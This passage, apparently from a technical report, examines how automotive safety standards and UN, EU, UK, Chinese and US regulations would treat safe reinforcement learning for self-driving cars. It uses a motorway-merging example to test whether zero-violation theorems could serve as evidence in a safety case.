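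Salay and Czarnecki discuss 14 existing requirements in detail. Three of them, on programming languages, coding guidelines and design principles, mostly don't apply to machine learning. A fourth requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, and would need new measures for neural networks. Most of the others apply at least in part. Salay and Czarnecki reworded three requirements and proposed 12 new ones.

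Under one of the new requirements, developers must assess whether ordinary programming could meet a safety requirement before they use machine learning, and if it could, they must program it. In Salay and Czarnecki's example, detecting "all pedestrians within 10 meters" needs learning, but detecting all obstacles within that distance does not. This would have a large effect on the merging car, because a minimum gap for merging is easy to program. The learned policy would then choose only among gaps that the programmed rule allows, which Salay and Czarnecki call a *safety envelope*. The guarantee would come from the programmed part, so a theorem about safe exploration would matter much less.

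Another proposal would require developers to analyse whether the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, represents safety adequately. This is the closest the assessment comes to constrained learning, though analysing the loss function does not provide a bound on violations.

The existing rules on testing are harder to reconcile with a budget. Salay and Czarnecki read Part 6 as making every failure on the test set serious at every ASIL. Hardware is allowed a very low rate of random failures because nobody can eliminate them, but developers can fix any known software error. The policy from the earlier example, which had severe close calls in five merges out of 100, meets its budget on average, but a test engineer who counted those merges as failures would have to explain each one.

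The assessment is limited to *supervised learning*, in which software learns from examples labelled with the right answer, although Salay and Czarnecki expected many of the findings to carry over to other kinds of machine learning. They also assumed that machine learning implements single components within a conventional design, not a whole system from camera to steering wheel. The 2011 edition they assessed is no longer in force. ISO published the second edition of Part 6 in December 2018 and confirmed it in 2024.

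A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. The drafts of Part 8 and of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), on hardware, went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted publication in 2027, with Part 6 tailored to machine learning and a longer annex on configuring it. The ballot dates are compatible with that forecast, though it is nearly three years old.

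### Scenarios and acceptance criteria under ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers cases where a car does something dangerous, such as pulling out in front of a lorry, even though nothing in it has broken. ISO attributes these cases to a *functional insufficiency*, which is a gap in the specification or a limit on what the technology can do. An insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour only under a *triggering condition*. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the motorway. The insufficiency is the limited accuracy of the system's perception, and the triggering condition is whatever feature of the sign led to the mistake.

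In the merge example, suppose the designers left the acceleration of the car behind out of the state. That omission is the insufficiency, and it is present on every journey. The triggering condition is a driver behind who speeds up to close the gap. The hazardous behaviour is moving into the closing gap. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on the surrounding traffic and how quickly the other driver brakes.

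A badly chosen cost function is also an insufficiency of specification. ISO gives the similar example of a cruise control that follows too closely because its distance specification was incomplete. A zero-violation theorem does not rule out this error, because the algorithm will satisfy a constraint on a bad cost function as reliably as on a good one.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For the merging car, the four areas might look like this:

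| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A lorry holds a steady speed and leaves an 80-metre gap | A mix of weather and traffic that nobody tested, but that the car would handle well |
| Hazardous | The driver behind speeds up to close the gap | A long, empty low-loader that the sensors report as two vehicles with a gap between them |

Strictly, the low-loader scenario became known as soon as someone thought of it, so it now belongs in the left-hand column. Developers search for hazardous scenarios they have missed so that they can deal with them by improving the system, restricting its use or handing control to someone else. If the car cannot cope with drivers who close gaps, the manufacturer could limit its use to slip roads with light traffic. The developers must evaluate the remaining risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately.

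Reinforcement learning in a simulator may turn up hazards that no engineer thought of, because the software tries so many manoeuvres. But it can only encounter what the simulator contains. If the simulator has no low-loaders, a million episodes without a violation provide no evidence about how the software handles them. The theorems assume that all episodes come from one process with fixed probabilities, but an unknown scenario may well have zero probability in the simulator and a nonzero probability on the road.

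The *acceptance criterion* sets how much risk may remain. Under ISO's definition, it can be a number or a qualitative principle, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. It can be based on accident statistics or on a comparison with something drivers already cope with. For example, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted steering correction by a lane-keeping system to a gust of wind from the side.

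A *validation target* is the test result that developers use to argue that they have met the acceptance criterion. If human drivers collide once in two million merges on similar roads (an invented figure), the criterion could be that the automated car collides no more often, and the validation target could be a certain number of merges without a collision. The statistics of rare events determine how large that number has to be. ISO leaves both values to the developer, and its own examples use placeholders: one accident per X kilometres, or no hazardous behaviour during a run of Y hours.

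A budget and an acceptance criterion both limit risk, but in different units. The merging car's budget of 0.5 limits a sum of inverse times to collision, while the criterion limits the number of crashes. To use one to support the other, a developer would need evidence of how many collisions correspond to a given cost, which the theorem does not provide.

As evidence, ISO lists technical reviews, test cases that cover the relevant scenarios well, deliberate injection of triggering conditions, simulation, test tracks and long-term driving. Developers also have to verify sensing, planning and actuation separately, and then the integrated system. A learned merging policy would be part of planning. The 2022 edition added activities after the sale, including monitoring incidents in the field.

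An annex to ISO 21448 on specific aspects of SOTIF has a section on machine learning, which Simkin (2023) lists as "Implications for Machine Learning" in *AI and Functional Safety*. The annex is informative, so it contains guidance but no requirements. The machine learning works in the standard's bibliography are mostly about interpreting neural networks and estimating their uncertainty.

### The assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800

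In November 2024, Ullrich and colleagues judged that automotive AI safety standards covered data and the full system life cycle less thoroughly than general AI standards did. ISO/PAS 8800, published a month later, has long clauses on both. It is a *publicly available specification*, which ISO can issue faster than a full international standard.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends the two older standards to the AI parts of a vehicle. Developers must first decide which parts of the car each document covers. They then treat malfunctions of the AI system under an adapted ISO 26262 and its functional insufficiencies under an extended ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies this process to software that estimates a battery's charge, but does not use ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. The merging car has complex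 sensors, so it needs all three documents.

ISO/PAS 8800 states that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk, because AI has so many uses in vehicles and changes so quickly. It instead sets out how to build an *assurance argument* for a specific project, which is much the same as a safety case for the AI parts.

The argument starts from requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what goes into them: what the function should do, the safety requirements already assigned to the AI system, a definition of the possible inputs, the AI safety properties, the safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation.

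For the merging policy, the input definition would include the range of gaps and closing speeds, the number of vehicles, the weather and the likely errors in each measurement. The safety properties are a subset of those in ISO/IEC 22989, a general AI vocabulary covering properties such as robustness and predictability. A robustness requirement could be that a one-metre error in the measured gap must not change the decision from waiting to going, except very close to the threshold.

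Developers then choose an architecture and design measures. The measures listed in the headings of ISO's August 2024 draft include redundancy, robust training, checks on whether the software's confidence matches its accuracy, handling of inputs unlike the training data, and monitoring of the environment while driving. Testing and safety analysis follow, and the published text separates virtual from physical tests. The argument must combine quantitative targets with qualitative reasoning, and developers must re-evaluate it periodically once the cars are on the road.

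Much of this suits supervised learning better than reinforcement learning. The detailed guidance on deriving requirements for machine learning has "supervised machine learning" in its heading, and so does the example argument in the 2024 draft. An engineer can set a maximum error rate for interpreting images because there is usually a right answer. This is harder for merging, where several gaps may be acceptable and the quality of a choice depends on what happens over the next ten seconds.

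The clause on data raises a similar difficulty. It covers the life cycle of a dataset, from safety analysis and requirements to design, verification, validation and maintenance. That makes sense for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a log of journeys. But a policy that learns in a simulator produces its own data, which depends on what it has learned so far. Developers would need to examine the simulator, the reward and the cost function, and it's not obvious how to apply a dataset life cycle to them.

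BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), a worked example from the British standards body, also covers a typical supervised learning task, applying ISO/PAS 8800 to an object detector. Work on a technical report with more automotive use cases began in June, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), a project notice from DIN, the German standards body.

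*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a more basic criticism. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that developers have already broken down the acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle into error rates or similar targets for the AI component, and it refers them to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for that breakdown. The paper argues that those standards do not provide it for cars that drive themselves while a person stands by to take over.

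The merge shows why the step is hard. If the car may collide once in two million merges, the sensors, the policy and the brakes could each get a third of that risk, or one collision in six million merges. But their errors interact. For example, a two-metre radar error is tolerable if the policy accepts only large gaps, but not if it accepts small ones. So the policy's share of the risk depends on the radar, and vice versa. The designers of a constrained Markov decision process would need the policy's share to set its budget, and would have to work it out without help from the standard.

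For a car that keeps learning after it is sold, the most relevant heading is probably "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". It suggests that updates are made one at a time, each with its own checks. If the car had to wait for a new validation after every episode, it could not apply what it learned on one slip road to the next.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists a companion document, ISO/TS 5083 (2025), on the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to vehicle-level documents such as ISO/TS 5083, which has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

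### UL 4600 and the independent assessor

UL published a third edition of UL 4600, its standard for safety cases, in March 2023. The standard is *goal-based*, meaning it lists the topics a safety case must address and lets the developer choose the arguments and evidence. It does not prescribe any sensor, architecture or learning method, or set a maximum accident rate or minimum number of test miles.

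It gives developers long lists of prompts in place of such limits, and many of the prompts are about hazards that are easy to forget. The developer must address some prompts in every safety case, and may set others aside with a good reason. For the merge, the safety case would need to cover what the car does when no gap opens, how it behaves if a sensor is dirty, and whether the tests included drivers who behave badly. The developer could support a claim about the driving policy with simulations, road tests, analysis or a proof.

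Someone independent of the development team then has to assess the safety case. This matters because the developer chose both the claims and the evidence for them. If the developer cites a zero-violation theorem, an assessor could reasonably ask how the developer knows the baseline policy is safe, or whether real traffic has the fixed probabilities the proof assumes.

The developer must also define *safety performance indicators* (SPIs), measured quantities that show whether a claim still holds in service. Suppose the developer claims in the safety case that no more than one merge in 10,000 brings the car within two seconds of a collision. The SPI is the actual rate in the fleet. If that rate is five in 10,000, the claim is false even if nobody has crashed, and the developer has to find out why. A change in how other people drive could be the cause. A bound proved for the training period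 does not detect such a change, so the theorem cannot replace an SPI.

### Reinforcement learning in the public parts of the ISO documents

ISO sells the full standards but publishes their scopes and contents pages for free, along with the introductions, definitions and bibliographies of some. Reinforcement learning, regret and bounds on constraint violation do not appear in these parts of ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800, or in the published scopes of ISO 26262.

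This rules out a clause or annex with reinforcement learning in its title, but the text could still contain a sentence or paragraph about it. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are 181 and 172 pages long, and the second has a subclause on types of AI models where a short description of reinforcement learning would fit naturally. A requirement to prove a regret bound is much less likely. ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 "does not focus on the details of any specific AI methods", and gives deep neural networks as an example, so guidance on one family of learning algorithms would go against its scope.

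The public parts of these documents do not forbid reinforcement learning. ISO describes the guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 as "not restricted to specific AI methods". A developer may use a learned merging policy and include a theorem in the assurance argument, but will find no stated criteria for judging the theorem.

That could change with the next version. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026 and has abandoned two preliminary projects to revise it. On 7 October it registered the first two parts of a full international standard, to be called ISO 8800. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain requirements that do not depend on the technology, and later parts are to refine them for specific AI methods. So far ISO has named only machine learning, but a part on reinforcement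 learning would fit the plan.

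## What regulators require before a driverless car is approved

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 let developers choose their own arguments for why a car is safe, but an approval authority can reject those arguments and keep the car off the market. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

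### Two UN texts and their legal force

The forum adopted the rules as two regulations with closely matching technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) falls under the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under the 1998 agreement, which also includes countries without type approval.

Twelve members of the 1998 agreement, including the United States, China and the EU, have already established GTR 26 by consensus vote, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each country still decides for itself whether and how to put it into domestic law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. A country that concludes it cannot do so gives the forum its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical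 Regulation* (2026).

R185 will have more direct force, but it remains a draft until the six-month objection period ends in late January 2027. Even if it takes effect then, it will not apply everywhere. According to the United Nations notice, it does not bind members that object, and members that accept it can give notice that they won't start applying it on that date.

According to the notice, the regulation's text is in ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, as long as the ADS performs the whole driving task. This includes *Level 3* systems, which drive themselves, for example on a motorway, but need a person to take over when they reach their limits. The regulation does not cover adaptive cruise control or other driver assistance.

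### What a manufacturer has to show

R185 contains no standard merging test with a pass mark. According to session reports at GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the two texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

A *safety management system* is the set of processes a company uses to keep its cars safe, both during development and once they are on the road. Sidley describes periodic internal and external audits of this system. For the merging car, an auditor might ask who approved the last change to the cost function, or how a report of a near miss reaches the engineers who train the policy. Auditing the company rather than the car seems sensible for software that no authority could check line by line, though a well-run company can still produce a policy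 that misjudges gaps.

The manufacturer must make a safety case, arguing with evidence that the car's ADS poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain. A government authority reviews the argument. This is the type approval authority under R185, but it may be another assessor under GTR 26, depending on the country.

The draft of GTR 26 also contained general requirements for how the car drives. One is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". When a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements and mandated no specific technology.

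A budget on expected cost limits only an average, so it fits awkwardly with that sentence about collisions. The regulation presumably tolerates some risk too, since the manufacturer has to rule out only *unreasonable* risk. But a developer whose car pulled out in front of a lorry could hardly defend it by showing that the average cost was within budget.

Deciding what counts as a cost is also difficult. In May an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user" in the UN texts. Some other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The experts agreed to look at the proposal again in July. Designers of a learned policy face the same choice, because training gives the policy no incentive to avoid a deer unless hitting one adds to its cost or reduces its reward.

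The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible, and the authority can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests if it has doubts. If a car needed 38 metres to stop in the simulator but 44 metres on a wet track, the manufacturer would have to correct the simulator or stop relying on it for merges in the rain.

Checking simulation results against track and road tests is especially important for reinforcement learning, because the policy may have learned in the same simulator that produces the evidence. If simulated drivers always brake for a merging car, the policy will learn to push in, and further tests in that simulator will show no collisions. Track and road tests can reveal that real drivers don't always brake.

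After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars, investigate safety-relevant events and report them. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, lists three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. Each car also needs a data recorder for safety-related events. Safety performance indicators can support this monitoring, and the European Commission has been testing candidates.

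The authorities still have a lot to work out. In a paper of 30 September, the UK pointed out that some requirements in R185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. The UK also asked whether to keep, align, simplify or remove the section on assessment (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### The competent and careful driver

An automated driving system (ADS) must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This driver is hypothetical and can't be tested, so each manufacturer has to decide how to represent one.

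A proposed amendment to the UN's guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes two broad approaches. A manufacturer can compare the car with a reference driver, such as a model with a fixed reaction time and braking force like those in UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping. Or it can start from driving behaviour, such as the gap a careful person leaves when merging. Manufacturers may combine approaches and must explain their choice, but no approach is presumed better than the others. Manufacturers should also select and process data about human drivers appropriately.

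The selection of drivers can change the result considerably. Suppose that people collide 100 times in 200 million merges, or once in two million. Drunk, distracted or speeding drivers account for 10 million of those merges and 40 of the collisions. The remaining drivers then collide 60 times in 190 million merges, or about once in 3.2 million. A car that only just matches the average driver would have about 1.6 times as many collisions as the careful ones. (All these figures are invented.)

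Consumer Reports told NHTSA in February that the comparison with a good driver is useful as a general concept but insufficient without objective criteria for evaluating it. The criticism is fair, because two manufacturers could use different data and models and both claim to have matched the same driver. But a single formula for every road and climate would probably be wrong for many of them. In the organisation's December 2024 survey, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary cars, so matching a good driver may not satisfy the public.

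A developer could use the comparison to choose the budget for a constrained Markov decision process. It would record careful drivers on slip roads, calculate the cost of each merge from the time to collision, and set the budget to the average cost. A zero-violation guarantee would then mean that, with the stated probability, no policy used during learning has a higher expected cost than those drivers' average. The manufacturer would still need to show that a higher cost corresponds to more real collisions.

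The UN's *Guidance and Interpretation Document* is meant to make such judgements more consistent between countries. The working party on automated vehicles submitted the latest version on 13 November for the forum's session of 16–20 November, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It covers the evidence manufacturers should provide, driving in normal, critical and failure situations, test environments, the structure of the safety case and monitoring after sale. The guidance explains the rules, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the May draft as introducing no new obligations.

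The public summaries of R185, GTR 26 and the guidance do not mention reinforcement learning or proofs about it. Requiring a theorem would also be unusual for rules that set no numerical limits and prescribe no technology. A manufacturer could include a theorem in its safety case, and the authority would decide how much weight to give it.

### Learning after approval

In June 2024 the UN forum adopted a short document on AI in road vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), its recommendations include validating and assessing AI systems before deployment. Software updates should not significantly modify a certified function unless the manufacturer seeks recertification.

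The document is not binding. Its drafters first called it a resolution but changed this to "guidance document" in January 2024 to reflect the text's maturity at the time. Two months later, the representatives of Canada and the European Commission still thought the forum did not need to endorse it, while the carmakers' association OICA wanted an endorsement as a first foundation.

Much depends on the word "significantly". An authority may not care if retraining changes the smallest gap the merging car will accept from 60 metres to 59.5, but it would be more likely to care about a change to 40 metres. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) defines a *tactical function* to include deciding whether to change lanes, when to start a manoeuvre and how fast to drive. A merging policy decides all of these, so any useful retraining will probably change something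 that the authority assessed.

A more recent UN working document on AI in vehicle safety systems is stricter. According to the summary at GlobalAutoRegs, regulated systems do not train incrementally in the field. Retraining produces a new version of the system, which the manufacturer must verify, validate and have assessed again before installing it under UN Regulation No. 156, the rules for software updates. The document lists reinforcement learning as one of the principal approaches to AI, so the regulators' objection is evidently to learning while in use rather than to the technique itself.

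An algorithm like OptPess-LP, which recalculates its policy before every episode, cannot work under these conditions. If a manufacturer sold 1,000 cars that each merged twice a day and learned from each other, they could produce 730,000 versions of the policy in a year. All of them might be within budget, but the authority would have assessed only the version in the original safety case.

A manufacturer can sell the car with a fixed policy and collect data from the fleet. It then retrains the policy at its own premises, tests the new version, obtains a new approval if the change is significant, and sends out an update. The cars it has sold don't explore, so a guarantee about exploration is of little use for them. It might be more useful for the manufacturer's test vehicles, which drive in traffic before approval and usually have a safety driver on board.

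An authority could also approve a range of behaviour in advance. For example, it could check that the car merges safely with any minimum gap between 60 and 90 metres, then let it learn which gap works best on each slip road. Learning within that range arguably wouldn't modify the certified function. The 2024 recommendations seem to allow this, but the later document's wording on training in the field does not. A zero-violation theorem would not be enough to define the range, because it limits the expected cost and not the gaps a car may choose.

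### Unfinished UN work on artificial intelligence

The proposal to set up a UN group on AI, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, stated that approval authorities and the technical services that test for them lack a frame of reference for auditing AI development. An authority without one would struggle to check the assumptions of a proof about reinforcement learning.

The group produced a draft reference document for the forum's June session this year. It describes uses of AI in regulated safety systems, the risks at each stage of a system's life and some ways to manage them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* mentions seven system-wide risks, including poor documentation, inadequate governance and gradual drift in a company's processes. Most of the suggested remedies come from documents that carmakers already use, such as ISO 26262, ISO 21448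 and the UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates.

An earlier draft, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, listed black-box behaviour and lack of robustness among the risks of models and training. Under data management, it listed *distribution shift*, a difference between conditions on the road and those in the training data. Zero-violation theorems assume fixed probabilities, and so exclude distribution shift, which the regulators regard as a risk to manage.

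In October Japan proposed how to approach *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Japan sees advantages in them, such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps. It is also concerned that authorities cannot see how such a model reaches its decisions, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. Japan's plan is to identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments.

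End-to-end systems would also make the existing theorems harder to apply. Kitamura and colleagues, for instance, assume a known list of features in which rewards, costs and transitions are exactly linear. A model that works directly from camera images may have no such list, and an authority has no separate merging policy to compare with the one in the proof.

The Netherlands also presented the idea of an *AI management system* the same month, to sit alongside the existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Authorities would regulate how a company handles its data, develops and checks its models, controls changes and monitors the results. Authorities would not need special tests for AI in each product, and manufacturers would not need a new approval for model updates.

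The Dutch proposal would help reinforcement learning the most, since a company with an approved process could retrain its policy as often as it liked. It would also require regulators to rely much more on the company and less on the finished car. A company might follow its process and still release a worse policy, and an authority that had stopped reviewing updates might find out only from accident reports. The presentation describes the system as a complement to the existing ones, so the safety case would presumably still apply. It is less clear whether a car could ever learn on its own, without someone at the company checking each version.

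None of this is likely to become law soon. The group responsible for R185 and GTR 26 has a mandate for at least two rounds of amendments. Draft proposals are due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### The EU, the UK, China and the United States

No major market requires a mathematical guarantee about learning. Markets differ in who examines the evidence before a car goes on sale, and the same examiner would review such a guarantee if a manufacturer offered one.

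| Market | Main rules | Who judges the evidence before sale | Guarantee about safe learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Regulation 2022/1426, in force | Approval authority or its technical service | Not required; could support the manufacturer's documentation |
| UK | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government | Not mentioned in the Act |
| China | GB 44721-2026, mandatory for new types from 1 July 2027 | Government | Not mentioned in public summaries; could support the safety case |
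| United States | No federal standard for how an ADS drives | Manufacturer | Not required; no federal review in which to present one |

**European Union.** The EU had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles four years before the UN did. According to a recital in those rules, automated driving is too complex for performance requirements and tests alone. Manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime.

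Unlike the UN texts, the 2022 regulation gives an indicative acceptance criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need nearly three years to cover ten million hours, so a manufacturer cannot establish such a rate through test driving before approval. A proof that bounded the rate of fatal crashes would be very valuable, but the theorems on constrained learning instead bound a cost function defined by the designers.

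So far, the EU has allowed driverless vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. In March 2026 the European Commission prepared to lift this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car finds its own space at no more than 30 km/h. The new rules require these cars to avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path in the direction of driving. This is an unusually strict, hard constraint that applies to every trip rather than to an average over trips.

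The approval authority checks compliance through tests rather than a proof. In one test, testers put the smallest detectable object in the car's path, for instance behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and see whether the car stops. In another, a second vehicle with right of way reaches a junction or merging area at about the same time as the car. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for more scenarios. A finite number of tests cannot show that a car will avoid every collision, but the important cases are much easier to cover in a restricted area with a low speed limit than on a motorway.

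**United Kingdom.** The goal of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, almost the same phrase as in R185. The government must set out the details in a statement of safety principles. The UK is also a party to the 1958 agreement, so it can approve vehicles under R185 once the regulation applies there.

In a paper in October, the UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered whether authorities could approve an ADS separately from the car, as they do tyres or lights. Carmakers that bought the same system would then avoid repeated assessments. But they also saw difficulties in dividing the requirements, getting suppliers and carmakers to share information, and deciding who is legally responsible. Safety proofs would have the same problem. The supplier of a merging policy might prove that the policy stays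 within its budget, assuming the car can brake at a certain rate, but only the carmaker would know whether that assumption holds with worn tyres.

GB 44721-2026, published on 30 July, is China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. At Level 4, nobody needs to be ready to take over. The standard replaces a voluntary version from 2024 and excludes automated parking. New vehicle types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types a year later.

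Under China's standard, authorities will assess driverless cars using methods that include conformity tests and a review of the safety case, according to IGARR's *China* (2026). Manufacturers must also run simulations, field tests and road tests during development, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Yicai's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* adds that the rules continue to apply throughout the vehicle's working life.

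If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be capable of changing lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it must stop within its lane. It must also switch on the hazard lights, and nobody can reactivate the automated driving system without first restarting the vehicle. Engineers can program most of this directly, which leaves less for a learned policy to decide in an emergency.

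China is also moving faster than the UN on AI. On 10 November a standards committee opened a consultation on six draft guidance documents about AI in vehicles, with comments due by 10 December, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Two of them cover developing and testing end-to-end systems, a subject that Japan has only just proposed discussing. The Chinese documents would not create binding requirements.

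**United States.** The US government voted for GTR 26 but does not have to adopt it. In March, Sidley considered it almost certain that the government would not copy the UN text into American regulations. NHTSA has meanwhile started to update its voluntary guidance. On 31 July it opened a docket for comments on possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, safety management systems and verification with advanced testing methods. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, though NHTSA may extend the deadline.

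In March 2026, NHTSA began to develop a standard for ADS driving performance, which would have more force than guidance. The law requires the standard to be objective, and a safety case is hard to write into such a standard because two competent reviewers may disagree about whether its argument is convincing. A bound on violations looks objective, but a test laboratory could not confirm the bound's assumptions, such as fixed probabilities for how other drivers react, by driving the finished car around a track.

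In February Representative Bob Latta introduced H.R. 7390, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an ADS and aim to replace the current mix of state rules with a federal framework. Consumer Reports wants states to keep their authority. It also warned NHTSA that adopting safety cases without independent assessment could turn them into a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. A manufacturer could then cite a zero-violation theorem without anyone outside the company checking whether the theorem's assumptions hold on a real slip road.

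## Whether a zero-violation theorem could serve as evidence in a safety case

Suppose a manufacturer claims in its safety case that a car joins motorways without unreasonable risk, and cites a zero-violation theorem as evidence. An independent assessor would have to work out what the theorem proves about the car and whether the theorem's assumptions hold on the road.

### Why the budget has to be positive

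The proofs start from a safe baseline policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. Costs are never negative, so the budget must be more than zero, as Yu and colleagues state explicitly. Kitamura and colleagues write the constraint as a minimum safety score instead, with the same effect. Their baseline must score above the minimum by some margin, so designers cannot set the minimum at the highest possible score.

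"Zero violation" therefore means that each policy's expected cost stays within a positive budget, not that there are no collisions. If the only cost is 1 for a collision, which ends the episode, then the expected cost is the probability of a collision and the budget is the highest probability allowed. With a budget of 0.001, the car could crash in one of every thousand merges for as long as it drives and still have zero violation.

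A developer could choose a much smaller budget, such as the hypothetical acceptance criterion used earlier of one collision in two million merges. The theorem would then limit the collision rate to what the criterion allows. But the developer would first need a baseline that collides less often than that, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about six million merges without a collision. Those merges would already be good evidence that the baseline merges safely, though slowly.

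### Limits on every step

Instantaneous hard constraints come closer to what most people would understand by zero violation. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) assigns a safety value to every transition (a state, an action and the state that follows), and no transition's value may exceed a fixed limit. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a transition over the limit, and a state is unsafe if it offers no safe action. For example, if a collision has a value of 1 and the limit is 0.5, the constraint rules out any policy that could ever collide.

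The algorithm identifies safe actions by working backwards from the end of the episode. It needs a set of transitions already known to be safe and a list of every state that could follow each action. Shi and colleagues explain that the algorithm may never try the best action if the list includes a dangerous state that cannot occur, and that the car may end up in a dangerous state if the list omits one that can.

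It is hard to see how anyone could write a useful list of possible events on a motorway. A tyre on the next lorry could burst during any merge, so with a complete list every action would count as unsafe, including waiting. If the designers leave out burst tyres, the algorithm can run, but its guarantee doesn't cover them. The algorithm of Zuo and colleagues needs no such list but permits violations during learning, and they point out that rare transitions into states with no safe way out can be difficult to identify.

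### Checking the assumptions

Wagner and Carlan (2024) write in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that arguments in safety cases are usually inductive, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without proving it. A theorem is deductive, but a developer still needs ordinary evidence that its assumptions are true of the car. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* uses Assurance 2.0, a method in which *side claims* justify the steps of an argument and *defeaters* are counterarguments. The developer must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. Each assumption of the theorem would need a side claim, and some have obvious defeaters.

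The checks below assume a merge of 100 steps. A step has a cost of 1 if the car is less than two seconds from hitting another vehicle and 0 otherwise. The budget is 20, and the baseline has a cost of 10.

The assumption about the baseline is probably the easiest to support. The baseline could be a conventional program that waits for a large gap, and the developer can measure its cost. If the cost averages 10 over 921 independent merges, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities, the expected cost is at most 15 with 99% confidence. Yu and colleagues assume that the developer knows the exact cost, but Liu and colleagues show that this can be relaxed. Kitamura and colleagues say that the developer can estimate the margin by running the baseline.

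However, the theorem limits the cost of later policies to the budget, not to the baseline. Their cost may reach 20, twice that of the policy the developer measured. An assessor who was satisfied with a cost of 10 would have to decide separately whether 20 is acceptable. Without a known baseline, the guarantee is weaker still. The bound on total violation in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* allows every episode of the initial search to be as unsafe as the model permits.

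Most of the theorems also need a finite list of states. A developer can produce one by grouping similar situations, such as by treating all gaps between 50 and 60 metres as one state. But a car following a cautious policy may encounter mostly 59-metre gaps in that group, while one following a bolder policy that first closes up on the car in front encounters mostly 51-metre gaps. What the software learned about the group under the first policy would then be wrong for the second. Smaller groups reduce this error but increase the number of states. The alternative is to find features in which costs and probabilities are exactly linear, but testing can only show that they are close to linear in the situations covered.

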